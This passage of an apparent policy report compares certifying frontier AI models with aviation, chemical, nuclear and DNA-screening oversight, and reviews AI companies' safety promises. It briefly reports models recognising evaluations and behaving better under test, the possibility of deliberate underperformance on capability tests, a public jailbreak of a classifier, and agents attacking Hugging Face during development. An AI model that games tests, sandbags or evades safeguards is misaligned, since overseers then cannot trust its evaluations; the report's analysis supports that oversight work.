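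Aircraft makers still want to use such networks. In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, two organizations that write aviation standards, set up a joint committee known as G-34/WG-114 to work out how. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which examined why engineers could not reliably apply the existing standards. According to a later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the difficulty is that humans can't directly understand the design of a complex trained model or directly trace its details to what the system is supposed to do.

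The committee's chairman at the time, Mark Roboff, suggested a way around this in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*. Examiners certify human pilots by approving the flight school and then taking the pilot on a check ride, without studying the pilot's neurons. Regulators could similarly check that an AI system's training data represented the real world, and then test the system in a simulator. However, an examiner can learn a lot from a few hours of flying partly because people resemble one another. A pilot who handles a crosswind well is unlikely to mistake a cloud for a runway. Neural networks sometimes make mistakes that no competent person would, so a network's good performance on one task is weaker evidence of how it will perform on another.

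Roboff hoped to have an accepted method by autumn 2022. The first ballot on the committee's draft closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the committee's standard, ED-324, as a draft due by the end of the year.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also writing regulations for AI in aviation. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by how much it leaves to people. At level 0 it only gathers and analyzes information, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human involvement. The agency's first proposed rules, from November 2025, cover levels 1 and 2, in which AI assists people or works under their oversight. The public comment period closed in March. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to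 the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the rules to particular areas of aviation.

Both texts leave out a great deal. Supervised learning trains a model on examples labeled with the right answer, while reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error with a reward. The entries for EASA draw on Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* and 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, a blog summary of the proposal.

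| | ED-324, first issue (draft) | EASA's first proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of learning covered | Supervised | Supervised and unsupervised |
| Models that keep learning in service | Excluded | Excluded |
| Severity of failure | Nothing worse than Level C, a major failure | Systems that could fail catastrophically are excluded |
| Left for later | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning and generative AI |

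A frontier model would be ineligible under almost every row. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train these models, and the failures people most want to prevent are catastrophic. EUROCAE does not expect to publish even a gap analysis for reinforcement learning until June 2027.

In June, EASA (2026) released a concept paper that covers reinforcement learning and level 3 systems, but the agency presents it as exploratory, not as rules that a company could use for certification.

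The exclusions reflect the limits of what engineers know how to demonstrate, and don't show that neural networks are unsafe. Within those limits, aviation is making progress. EASA asks applicants to state where a system will operate and what it should not be used for, then assesses the evidence within that scope. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI program manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency might certify an air traffic detection system in early 2026, with continuing safety checks in service. A general-purpose model has no limits comparable to that system's single task and setting.

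EASA also considers how much people rely on an AI tool. If somebody fully and independently checks its output, the tool may not need approval. By that reasoning, a model that drafts code for an engineer to review needs less proof than an agent that runs its own code overnight. But companies increasingly buy AI so that employees don't have to check everything, and the proof is missing for those uses.

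### What tests of frontier models can show

Because a model has no readable design, an assessor has to rely mainly on what it does. Capability tests measure whether the model can carry out a task, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. A failure is reassuring because a model that cannot do something dangerous needs few safeguards against it. The tests therefore have to be hard enough for the model to fail.

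METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about one hour. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* at 16 hours or more, and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person longer than eight hours, which leaves little data for estimating long time horizons. METR can write longer tasks, but it also has to estimate how long each takes a skilled person, and models keep improving in the meantime.

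Publishing an AI test can spoil it, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model on the answers. An aircraft maker, by contrast, knows in advance that it must empty a full cabin in 90 seconds, and the drill is still a fair test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which developers compete on benchmarks. Keeping the test questions private shrank the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. This was only a simulation, but a certifier would also have to choose whether to keep its questions private. Secret tests are harder to game, yet companies had good reason to complain in June 2026 that they did not know what they had to show.

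Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can prove that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt shows only that those people did not find one in the time they had. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter meant to block questions about dangerous weapons. In an early trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the filter on every forbidden question. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public in February 2025, and somebody found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

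### When the model knows it is a test

Tests also lose value if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

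Models appear to be increasingly aware that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found that Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned being tested in 22% of its scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released less than two months later, did so in 58%. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 because the model mentioned the possibility so often that Apollo would have learned little from the results. These figures depend on how artificial the scenarios are, and they count only cases in which a model stated its suspicion.

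Researchers have found that some models behave better when they appear to believe they are in a test.

A pilot on a check ride also knows it is a test, but this matters less because the check ride measures skill, and nobody can fake a good landing. To find out whether pilots follow the rules on ordinary flights, airlines look at flight recorder data. Testing an AI model's willingness to cause harm is more like checking whether a pilot follows the rules, so a model that knows it is being tested could behave differently. Capability tests do measure skill, but a model could do badly on purpose, just as a pilot could easily fake a bad landing, and when the ability being tested is dangerous, a poor result is the reassuring one.

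Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real use, and they can monitor models after release. But monitoring comes too late for a certifier, who has to decide before most of those records exist.

### Arguing the case for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's first formal use to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The regulator sets a goal and the company argues that it has met it, so nobody has to write a complete list of requirements in advance. This makes the method attractive for AI, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included it in their safety policies.

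A developer might start by claiming that releasing its model will not lead to a catastrophe. It would then list the events that could make this claim false, such as the model helping someone produce a biological weapon. For each event, it might argue that the model lacks the ability, or that safeguards would stop people from using that ability. It would support these arguments with evidence that includes capability tests and red-teaming. A reviewer could then see which evidence each claim depends on. If the model became too capable for a test to measure, or recognized that it was being tested, every claim that relied on that test would lose support.

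Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think most AI safety cases begin too late. A developer finishes the model, tests it, and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. They write that an aerospace engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that a test without a crash is only part of the evidence. An equivalent case for AI would cover choices such as whether to leave dangerous biology out of the training data. They also criticize a published example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on test results, with no argument for why they are enough.

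This would produce better safety cases, but it wouldn't remove the basic difficulty. An aerospace engineer can explain why a thicker blade makes an engine safer, whereas an AI developer who filters the training data has to test the model to find out how much difference the filter made.

Engineers usually judge risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues note that for a harm as severe as human extinction, even a negligible probability would seem to make the risk infinite. They suggest borrowing a British principle, under which a company must reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. At a nuclear plant, a regulator with its own experts can challenge the company's judgment that it has reached that point. In AI, the developer currently decides how much risk is left and whether everybody else should accept it.

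Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, has argued that safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A company that sets out to prove its product safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. This happened in aviation with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case, completed the year before, had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Feakins and colleagues call this kind of document "paper safety" and blame poor practice, not the safety-case method.

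### Harm before release and changes afterwards

Even with a perfect test, regulators would have to decide when to use it. An aircraft does no harm before it flies, and test pilots make its first flights away from crowded areas, so whoever controls the certificate controls nearly all of the danger to the public. But a frontier model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, as the agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins did. A thief could copy its parameters before release, and the developer's own staff may use it for months before any customer does. The model may also be most dangerous during this period, because testers sometimes switch off its safeguards to see everything it can do.

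A safety check at release does nothing to prevent harm during development. It would still be worth having, because release may give millions of people access to the model, including terrorists and criminals who couldn't use it while only its developer had access. The risk of early harm is therefore a reason to add checks during development and keep the one at release.

Evidence for checks during development is harder to get. Engineers can calculate the loads on an aircraft's wings and test its parts on the ground before its first flight. Before a training run, an AI developer can predict fairly well how accurately the model will guess the next word, but much less well which dangerous tasks it will be able to do. An inspector who visits halfway through training would be assessing a model that is still changing.

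Models also change after release, whereas a certified aircraft design stays fixed unless the regulator approves a modification. An aircraft owner who wants to install a new radio can show which wires and instruments it will affect, but further training to improve a model at one task may alter its behavior on others. The aviation drafts avoid the problem by excluding models that keep learning in service.

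A model can become more dangerous even if nobody alters its parameters. Suppose an assessor approves one as a chatbot, and a customer then connects it to an email account, a payment system and a program that runs code. A mistake that used to produce bad text can now send money to the wrong person. A certificate could cover one version of a model with a stated set of tools, and lapse if either changed. But developers sell access to customers who attach their own tools, so a certificate that narrow would not cover much of the model's use.

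### What would replace a type certificate

One reply from supporters of certification is to certify the developer as well as the model. Aviation regulators already judge software largely by how a company wrote and checked it, and the EU has begun to set expectations for how AI companies organize this work. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, interprets one part of the voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act. Under this part, a developer must assign four responsibilities for serious risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and providing assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

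Checking that a company has filled these jobs is much easier than measuring what its model might do. But to base a certificate on such checks, regulators would need evidence that companies with good procedures produce safe models. Aviation has decades of flights with software written to its standards, while AI has a short record, and OpenAI already had safety staff and a written safety framework when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Inspectors would also have to see how employees actually work, since a company can ignore its written procedures.

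OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 would deal with the timing by requiring a safety case before training continues. This is close to what Feakins and colleagues want, though they warn against writing a separate safety case for each stage, because decisions made at one stage affect the next. The developer would have to maintain a single case and revise it as the model changed. Regulators would need to decide when training pauses, and developers would have to predict what the model might be able to do before the next pause. Someone outside the company would also need the power to refuse permission to continue, because otherwise the developer would write the safety case, judge it and accept the remaining risk on the public's behalf.

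The last reply is to accept statistical evidence, as drug regulators do when nobody is sure how a medicine works. AI researchers have already run at least one such trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. The researchers randomly chose who could use AI models and who could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

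The result is reassuring, but with so few successes the trial could not rule out that the models had doubled people's chances of success. The other problem is that developers had released several stronger models by the time the results came out, whereas a drug stays the same molecule throughout its trials. A regulator that wanted such evidence would need larger trials that finish in weeks, or a rule that keeps a model off the market until the larger trials are done.

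Drug regulators also learn from patients after approval, and an AI regulator could do the same by letting a developer release a model in stages. This works for common harms. If a model gives bad medical advice once in 1,000 conversations, a release to 100,000 people will reveal it quickly. But if one user in a million wants to commit mass murder, there is only about a one-in-ten chance that the first 100,000 users include such a person, so a trouble-free trial gives almost no evidence about what will happen when one of them gets access. The makers of thalidomide and Vioxx withdrew them only after the drugs had harmed people. If an AI regulator also waited for evidence of harm, the first evidence could be an engineered pandemic that certification was supposed to prevent.

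## How self-regulation has fared under commercial pressure in other industries

When tests can't settle whether a product is safe, regulators have to rely on the judgment of people who know it well, most of whom work for the company that makes it. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, a September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, doubts that this can work when companies are racing each other. It argues that scientists may hold back when they compete but companies rarely do, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Other industries have tried similar arrangements, some with better results, and researchers have studied a few closely enough to suggest why.

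### Why Boeing employees sign for the FAA

The FAA has relied on people outside the agency for more than 50 years. Under its current program, set up in 2005, it authorizes manufacturers to run internal units that act on its behalf. At Boeing, engineers design and test a part, and colleagues in the unit then decide from the results whether it meets the FAA's requirements. Those colleagues represent the FAA when they sign, but they are Boeing employees.

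The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers partly because of its workload. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing. The FAA also delegates because the people who built a new system usually know it best. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reasons. The FAA was supposed to hand over routine findings and review new or dangerous features itself.

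In practice, manufacturers came to do nearly all the certification work on their own aircraft. In 2018, four American companies approved about 94% of it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. Those numbers alone don't prove that the FAA delegated too much. American aviation's safety record at the time made both Boeing and the FAA confident in the system.

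### How the MAX's software got through

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. It put larger engines on a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967, and the engines changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

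The worse an MCAS malfunction would be, the more proof of safety Boeing had to provide. Following federal guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, and it rated a malfunction in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic. The FAA allows major failures to be 10,000 times as frequent as catastrophic ones, so this rating greatly reduced what Boeing had to prove. It also allowed Boeing to rely on a single sensor.

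Boeing had evidence against this assumption. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They noted in the minutes that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of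 the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed with the plan.

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail stabilizer about four times as far as before. Within hours the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a part failed. One Boeing employee who represented the FAA had asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, and another raised a similar concern after a test flight in 2016. Their colleagues dismissed the 2016 warning, and nobody passed it to the FAA.

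On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, until the aircraft dived into the sea. On 10 March 2019 another bad reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after takeoff. The crashes killed all 346 people aboard the two planes.

The House investigators obtained a 2016 survey by Boeing of its employees who represented the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The pressure also reached the FAA, where managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor on the MAX and the 787. The committee called this regulatory capture.

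Democratic staff wrote the House report, but other investigators found similar problems. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, reported that after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's unit was not independent enough. Perhaps most worrying, the inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which means a fatal flaw could get through without anyone violating it.

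### What Congress changed and what Boeing got back

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each engineer a company picks to represent the agency, and the company's managers may not interfere with that engineer's work. The agency must also check a company's assumptions about pilots before it delegates findings on the most critical features, but the company still employs the people who make those findings.

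Commercial pressure also affected the new law. One clause would have stopped the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

In November 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the power to issue the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, the last check before delivery. FAA inspectors were still issuing the certificates in late 2023, when Alaska Airlines received a new MAX 9. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of that aircraft minutes after it left Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without its four bolts, and no one had recorded the job. The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its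 workers, and also faulted the FAA's oversight. Inspectors cannot see missing bolts behind the cabin wall of a finished aircraft, so issuing the final certificate did little to catch mistakes in the work Boeing still controlled.

The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 new MAX aircraft a month, according to Aerocorner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. It then returned Boeing's power to certify its own aircraft in steps. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks, which FAA (2025) said would free inspectors to watch the assembly line. Fortune (2025) reported a production increase the next month, and the cap had reached 47 a month by the following July, according to Werner's *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe* (2026).

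After Boeing and the FAA had spent eight months issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, FAA (2026) announced that inspections had found comparable quality in both sets of weeks. On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the power to issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. It still can't approve the design of the two unfinished MAX versions on its own.

Comparing alternate weeks was a sensible test, and better than the FAA's approach in 2023, when officials tried to return Boeing's authority over the 787 on the basis of three inspections, according to View from the Wing. But the test measured the quality of finished aircraft while Boeing knew the FAA was comparing results. It can't show whether an employee who represents the FAA would now report a design problem that could cost Boeing hundreds of millions of dollars. The Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth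 Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures* describes weaknesses that the inspector general found in October 2024 in how the FAA identifies and resolves production problems at Boeing. The test doesn't show whether the FAA has fixed them.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried something closer to pure self-regulation than Boeing, which had a regulator that could ground its aircraft. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies faced public anger and the prospect of new laws. In 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program that had begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters including pollution, plant safety and transport. Each company assessed its own progress,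 and for more than a decade the program did not require outside verification.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, reduced pollution. King and Lenox followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that companies must report to the government, weighted by toxicity. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. After the program began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than companies that had stayed out.

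Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001. Companies choose whether to join, which can make a simple comparison misleading, so the researchers used a statistical method meant to separate the effect of joining from other differences between members and nonmembers. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. Such methods depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check, but neither study found that the program reduced its members' pollution.

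The incentive to free-ride helps explain this. Suppose a company spends $10 million on cleaner equipment, and the improvement in the whole industry's reputation is worth $50 million. If 100 members share that benefit equally, the company gets back only $500,000. It does better by joining the self-regulation program for its good name and skipping the work, unless someone checks and can punish it. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

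Responsible Care did better on accidents. In a companion study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership cut a plant's accidents by about 70%. This is probably because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. Companies may need less supervision for dangers that threaten them directly. An AI developer, for example, may need less supervision to prevent a model from deleting the developer's own files than to prevent it from helping a stranger make a weapon.

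### The audit trial in Gujarat

An obvious remedy for self-assessment is an outside auditor. Since the 1990s, the Indian state of Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, with each factory choosing and paying a firm the regulator had approved. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a randomized trial, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

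They worked with the regulator and 473 factories, and randomly put about half of them into the new system for two years. It made these changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever the audit found.
- Engineers returned unannounced to about a fifth of the sites and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

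Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied.

The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much factories differ from one another). This drop is modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could fine them, cut off their power and water, or close them.

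Repeating a fifth of the measurements was enough to make lying risky, because an auditor who falsified ten reports would have only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding any re-checks.

The trial is the best evidence on how to make auditors honest, because the researchers chose at random which factories got the new system. However, they made most of the changes together, so the trial can't separate the effects of the central pool, the random assignment of auditors and the repeat visits. The auditors were also measuring smoke and waste water, where a reading is either right or wrong and a second engineer can check it with the same instrument.

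### How nuclear operators came to police one another

The strongest case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. Simpson and colleagues draw four of their eight lessons for AI from that industry. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it turned many Americans against nuclear power, including plants that had nothing to do with it. By the end of the year, the companies that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

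About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies' reactors. The team spends around two weeks watching operators at work, reading records and interviewing people. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but discloses them at a yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a bad rating is embarrassing. A bad rating is also expensive, because the industry's mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO, considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

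Nuclear plant operators had good reason to care about one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees writes that the industry believed another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. The law also requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million for each reactor an operator runs.

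Reactor performance improved a great deal. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was not the only cause, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also imposed many new rules after 1979 and operators gained experience.

Peer pressure did not always work by itself. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The company's top executives left only after the shutdown, when INPO took its criticism to the directors.

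Peers and regulators can also miss the same danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimeter of steel lining. Neither the industry's peer reviewers at INPO nor the federal regulator, the NRC, had caught it. The NRC had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the owner wait until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that the wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision.

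Nuclear operators had another advantage that AI companies lack. In the 1980s most of them sold electricity in areas where they had no competitors, at prices set to cover their costs. They could show visitors how they ran their reactors without risking the loss of customers, and they could usually recover what they spent on safety. INPO is therefore good evidence that companies can police one another when they share a danger, but much weaker evidence that they can do so while competing for the same market.

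### Screening orders for DNA

DNA synthesis companies compete for customers. They make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories, and customers could request sequences from dangerous viruses or toxins. In 2009 several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and to check who the customer is. No government required this screening when they set it up. The consortium says its members account for about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity.

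Screening costs money because software flags many harmless orders, which an expert then has to review. A company that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver faster, and a customer refused by one company can try another. The consortium has no power over companies that don't join.

A 2023 test suggested large gaps in how DNA suppliers screened orders. With the FBI's knowledge, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the DNA. The pieces were not dangerous by themselves, and no order contained a whole pandemic virus for the supplier to recognize. But screening that stops only undisguised orders gives little protection against someone trying to evade it.

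In a later case, the industry regulated itself well. Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. They privately told the software's makers, several of which released improvements before the findings appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The improved programs caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that were most likely to work. The companies cooperated quickly because the fix was cheap and a competitor's better filter did not hurt their business.

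Governments have been slow to require DNA suppliers to screen orders. In 2024 the White House announced that researchers with federal funding would have to buy DNA from suppliers that screen. The rule would not have covered private buyers, but it gave suppliers a commercial reason to comply. President Trump's May 2025 order on dangerous biological research told officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 no American statute required screening. The European Commission had proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025, but it needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Members of Congress have also introduced several bills, so the rules may have changed since this was written.

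### Who should pay, choose and re-check AI auditors

The table compares the arrangements on the points that seem to have mattered most.

| Arrangement | Who employed or chose the checker | Who checked the checker | Cost of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing and the 737 MAX | Boeing, under FAA authority | The FAA, with far fewer engineers | Delay, redesign and discounts to customers |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company assessed itself | Nobody | Very little |
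| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The regulator, rarely | Possible closure, but auditors seldom reported violations |
| Gujarat's new system | Researchers, at random | Engineers who repeated the measurements | Possible closure |
| INPO | A body that all operators funded | The NRC, which made its own inspections | Higher premiums, embarrassment and possible closure |
| DNA screening | Each company screened its own orders | Nobody, apart from occasional tests | A lost sale |

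Regulators with strong legal powers did not prevent the failures at Boeing or in Gujarat, because they seldom received honest findings. INPO gave honest early warnings about Peach Bottom, but they achieved little until the NRC acted. An AI auditor would likewise need the freedom to report bad news and somebody able to act on it.

Payment may be an even bigger problem for AI auditors than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, but only a few companies build frontier models, so an audit firm with three such clients could lose a third of its income if one left. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently explore alternatives to having developers pay their own auditors. One alternative would be to charge every developer above a certain size a levy and use the pooled money to pay auditors a fixed fee. Auditors might still favor a company because they hope to sell it other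 services or work there one day. Brundage and colleagues would therefore require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer would hire its own verifier from a list of licensed bodies. This resembles Gujarat's old system, in which companies chose auditors approved by the regulator. Licensing can keep out incompetent firms, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient of the competent ones. Anthropic's June framework includes an option to assign evaluators at random, which is much closer to the system that worked in Gujarat. There may be only a handful of qualified firms, and some will have conflicts of interest. But even a random draw among four firms would prevent a developer from rewarding a lenient one with next year's contract.

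The company should not control what the auditor sees, either. Brundage and colleagues say developers usually grant access through individual contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The outsiders who studied the Hugging Face attack took no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI still decided which questions they could investigate. Under such limits, even an honest auditor may miss the most important problem.

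Re-checking would cost much less than the audits. Six developers with two reports a year would produce 12 reports, and a second team could repeat part of the work on several of them. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that the first team examined, because otherwise any difference in the results could come from a later change. Re-checking an AI audit would be harder than measuring smoke again, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, though the second team can still establish whether the first ran the tests it described.

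Financial auditing offers one way to deal with commercial pressure. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a board, funded by a levy on listed companies, to inspect auditors' work. The inspectors mainly check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion, which they can do even when the opinion is a matter of judgment. In 2023 they found serious gaps in 46% of the audits they reviewed, although they choose many audits because they are riskier. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI auditors that could revoke their accreditation.

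The shared danger that made nuclear operators watch one another would be harder to copy. A catastrophe at one AI company would probably bring strict rules for all of them, but a smaller failure might just send its customers to a rival. Congress could give developers a shared financial stake by making every large one contribute if a company's model caused damage beyond its insurance. Each would then have a reason to want its competitors audited properly. Peer inspection, as at INPO, would be more difficult because an engineer from a rival laboratory would see the methods the company most wants to keep secret.

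Someone would still have to act on what the auditors found. The NRC could close Peach Bottom, and Gujarat's regulator could close a factory. In December 2026, an auditor who found a serious danger at an American AI company could warn its managers, but no regulator had routine authority to stop the company if they refused to act.

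## How AI companies have kept their own safety commitments

American AI companies are governed mainly by their own safety promises. They have made such promises since 2023, so there is now a record to judge, as there is for Boeing and the chemical industry.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect their models' parameters from theft. They also agreed to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, and support research on social harms and on problems such as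 cancer. The commitments would last until regulations covered the same issues, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would state the level at which the company would consider a risk intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below that level.

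These frameworks, usually called frontier safety policies, commit a developer in advance to particular safety measures if its models cross a stated threshold of dangerous ability (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Anthropic's AI Safety Levels work this way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High threshold, which calls for safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which calls for them during development too. In China, 17 companies promised in December 2024 to assess their models before releasing them, but Zhang and colleagues think regulators there should require full frontier safety policies.

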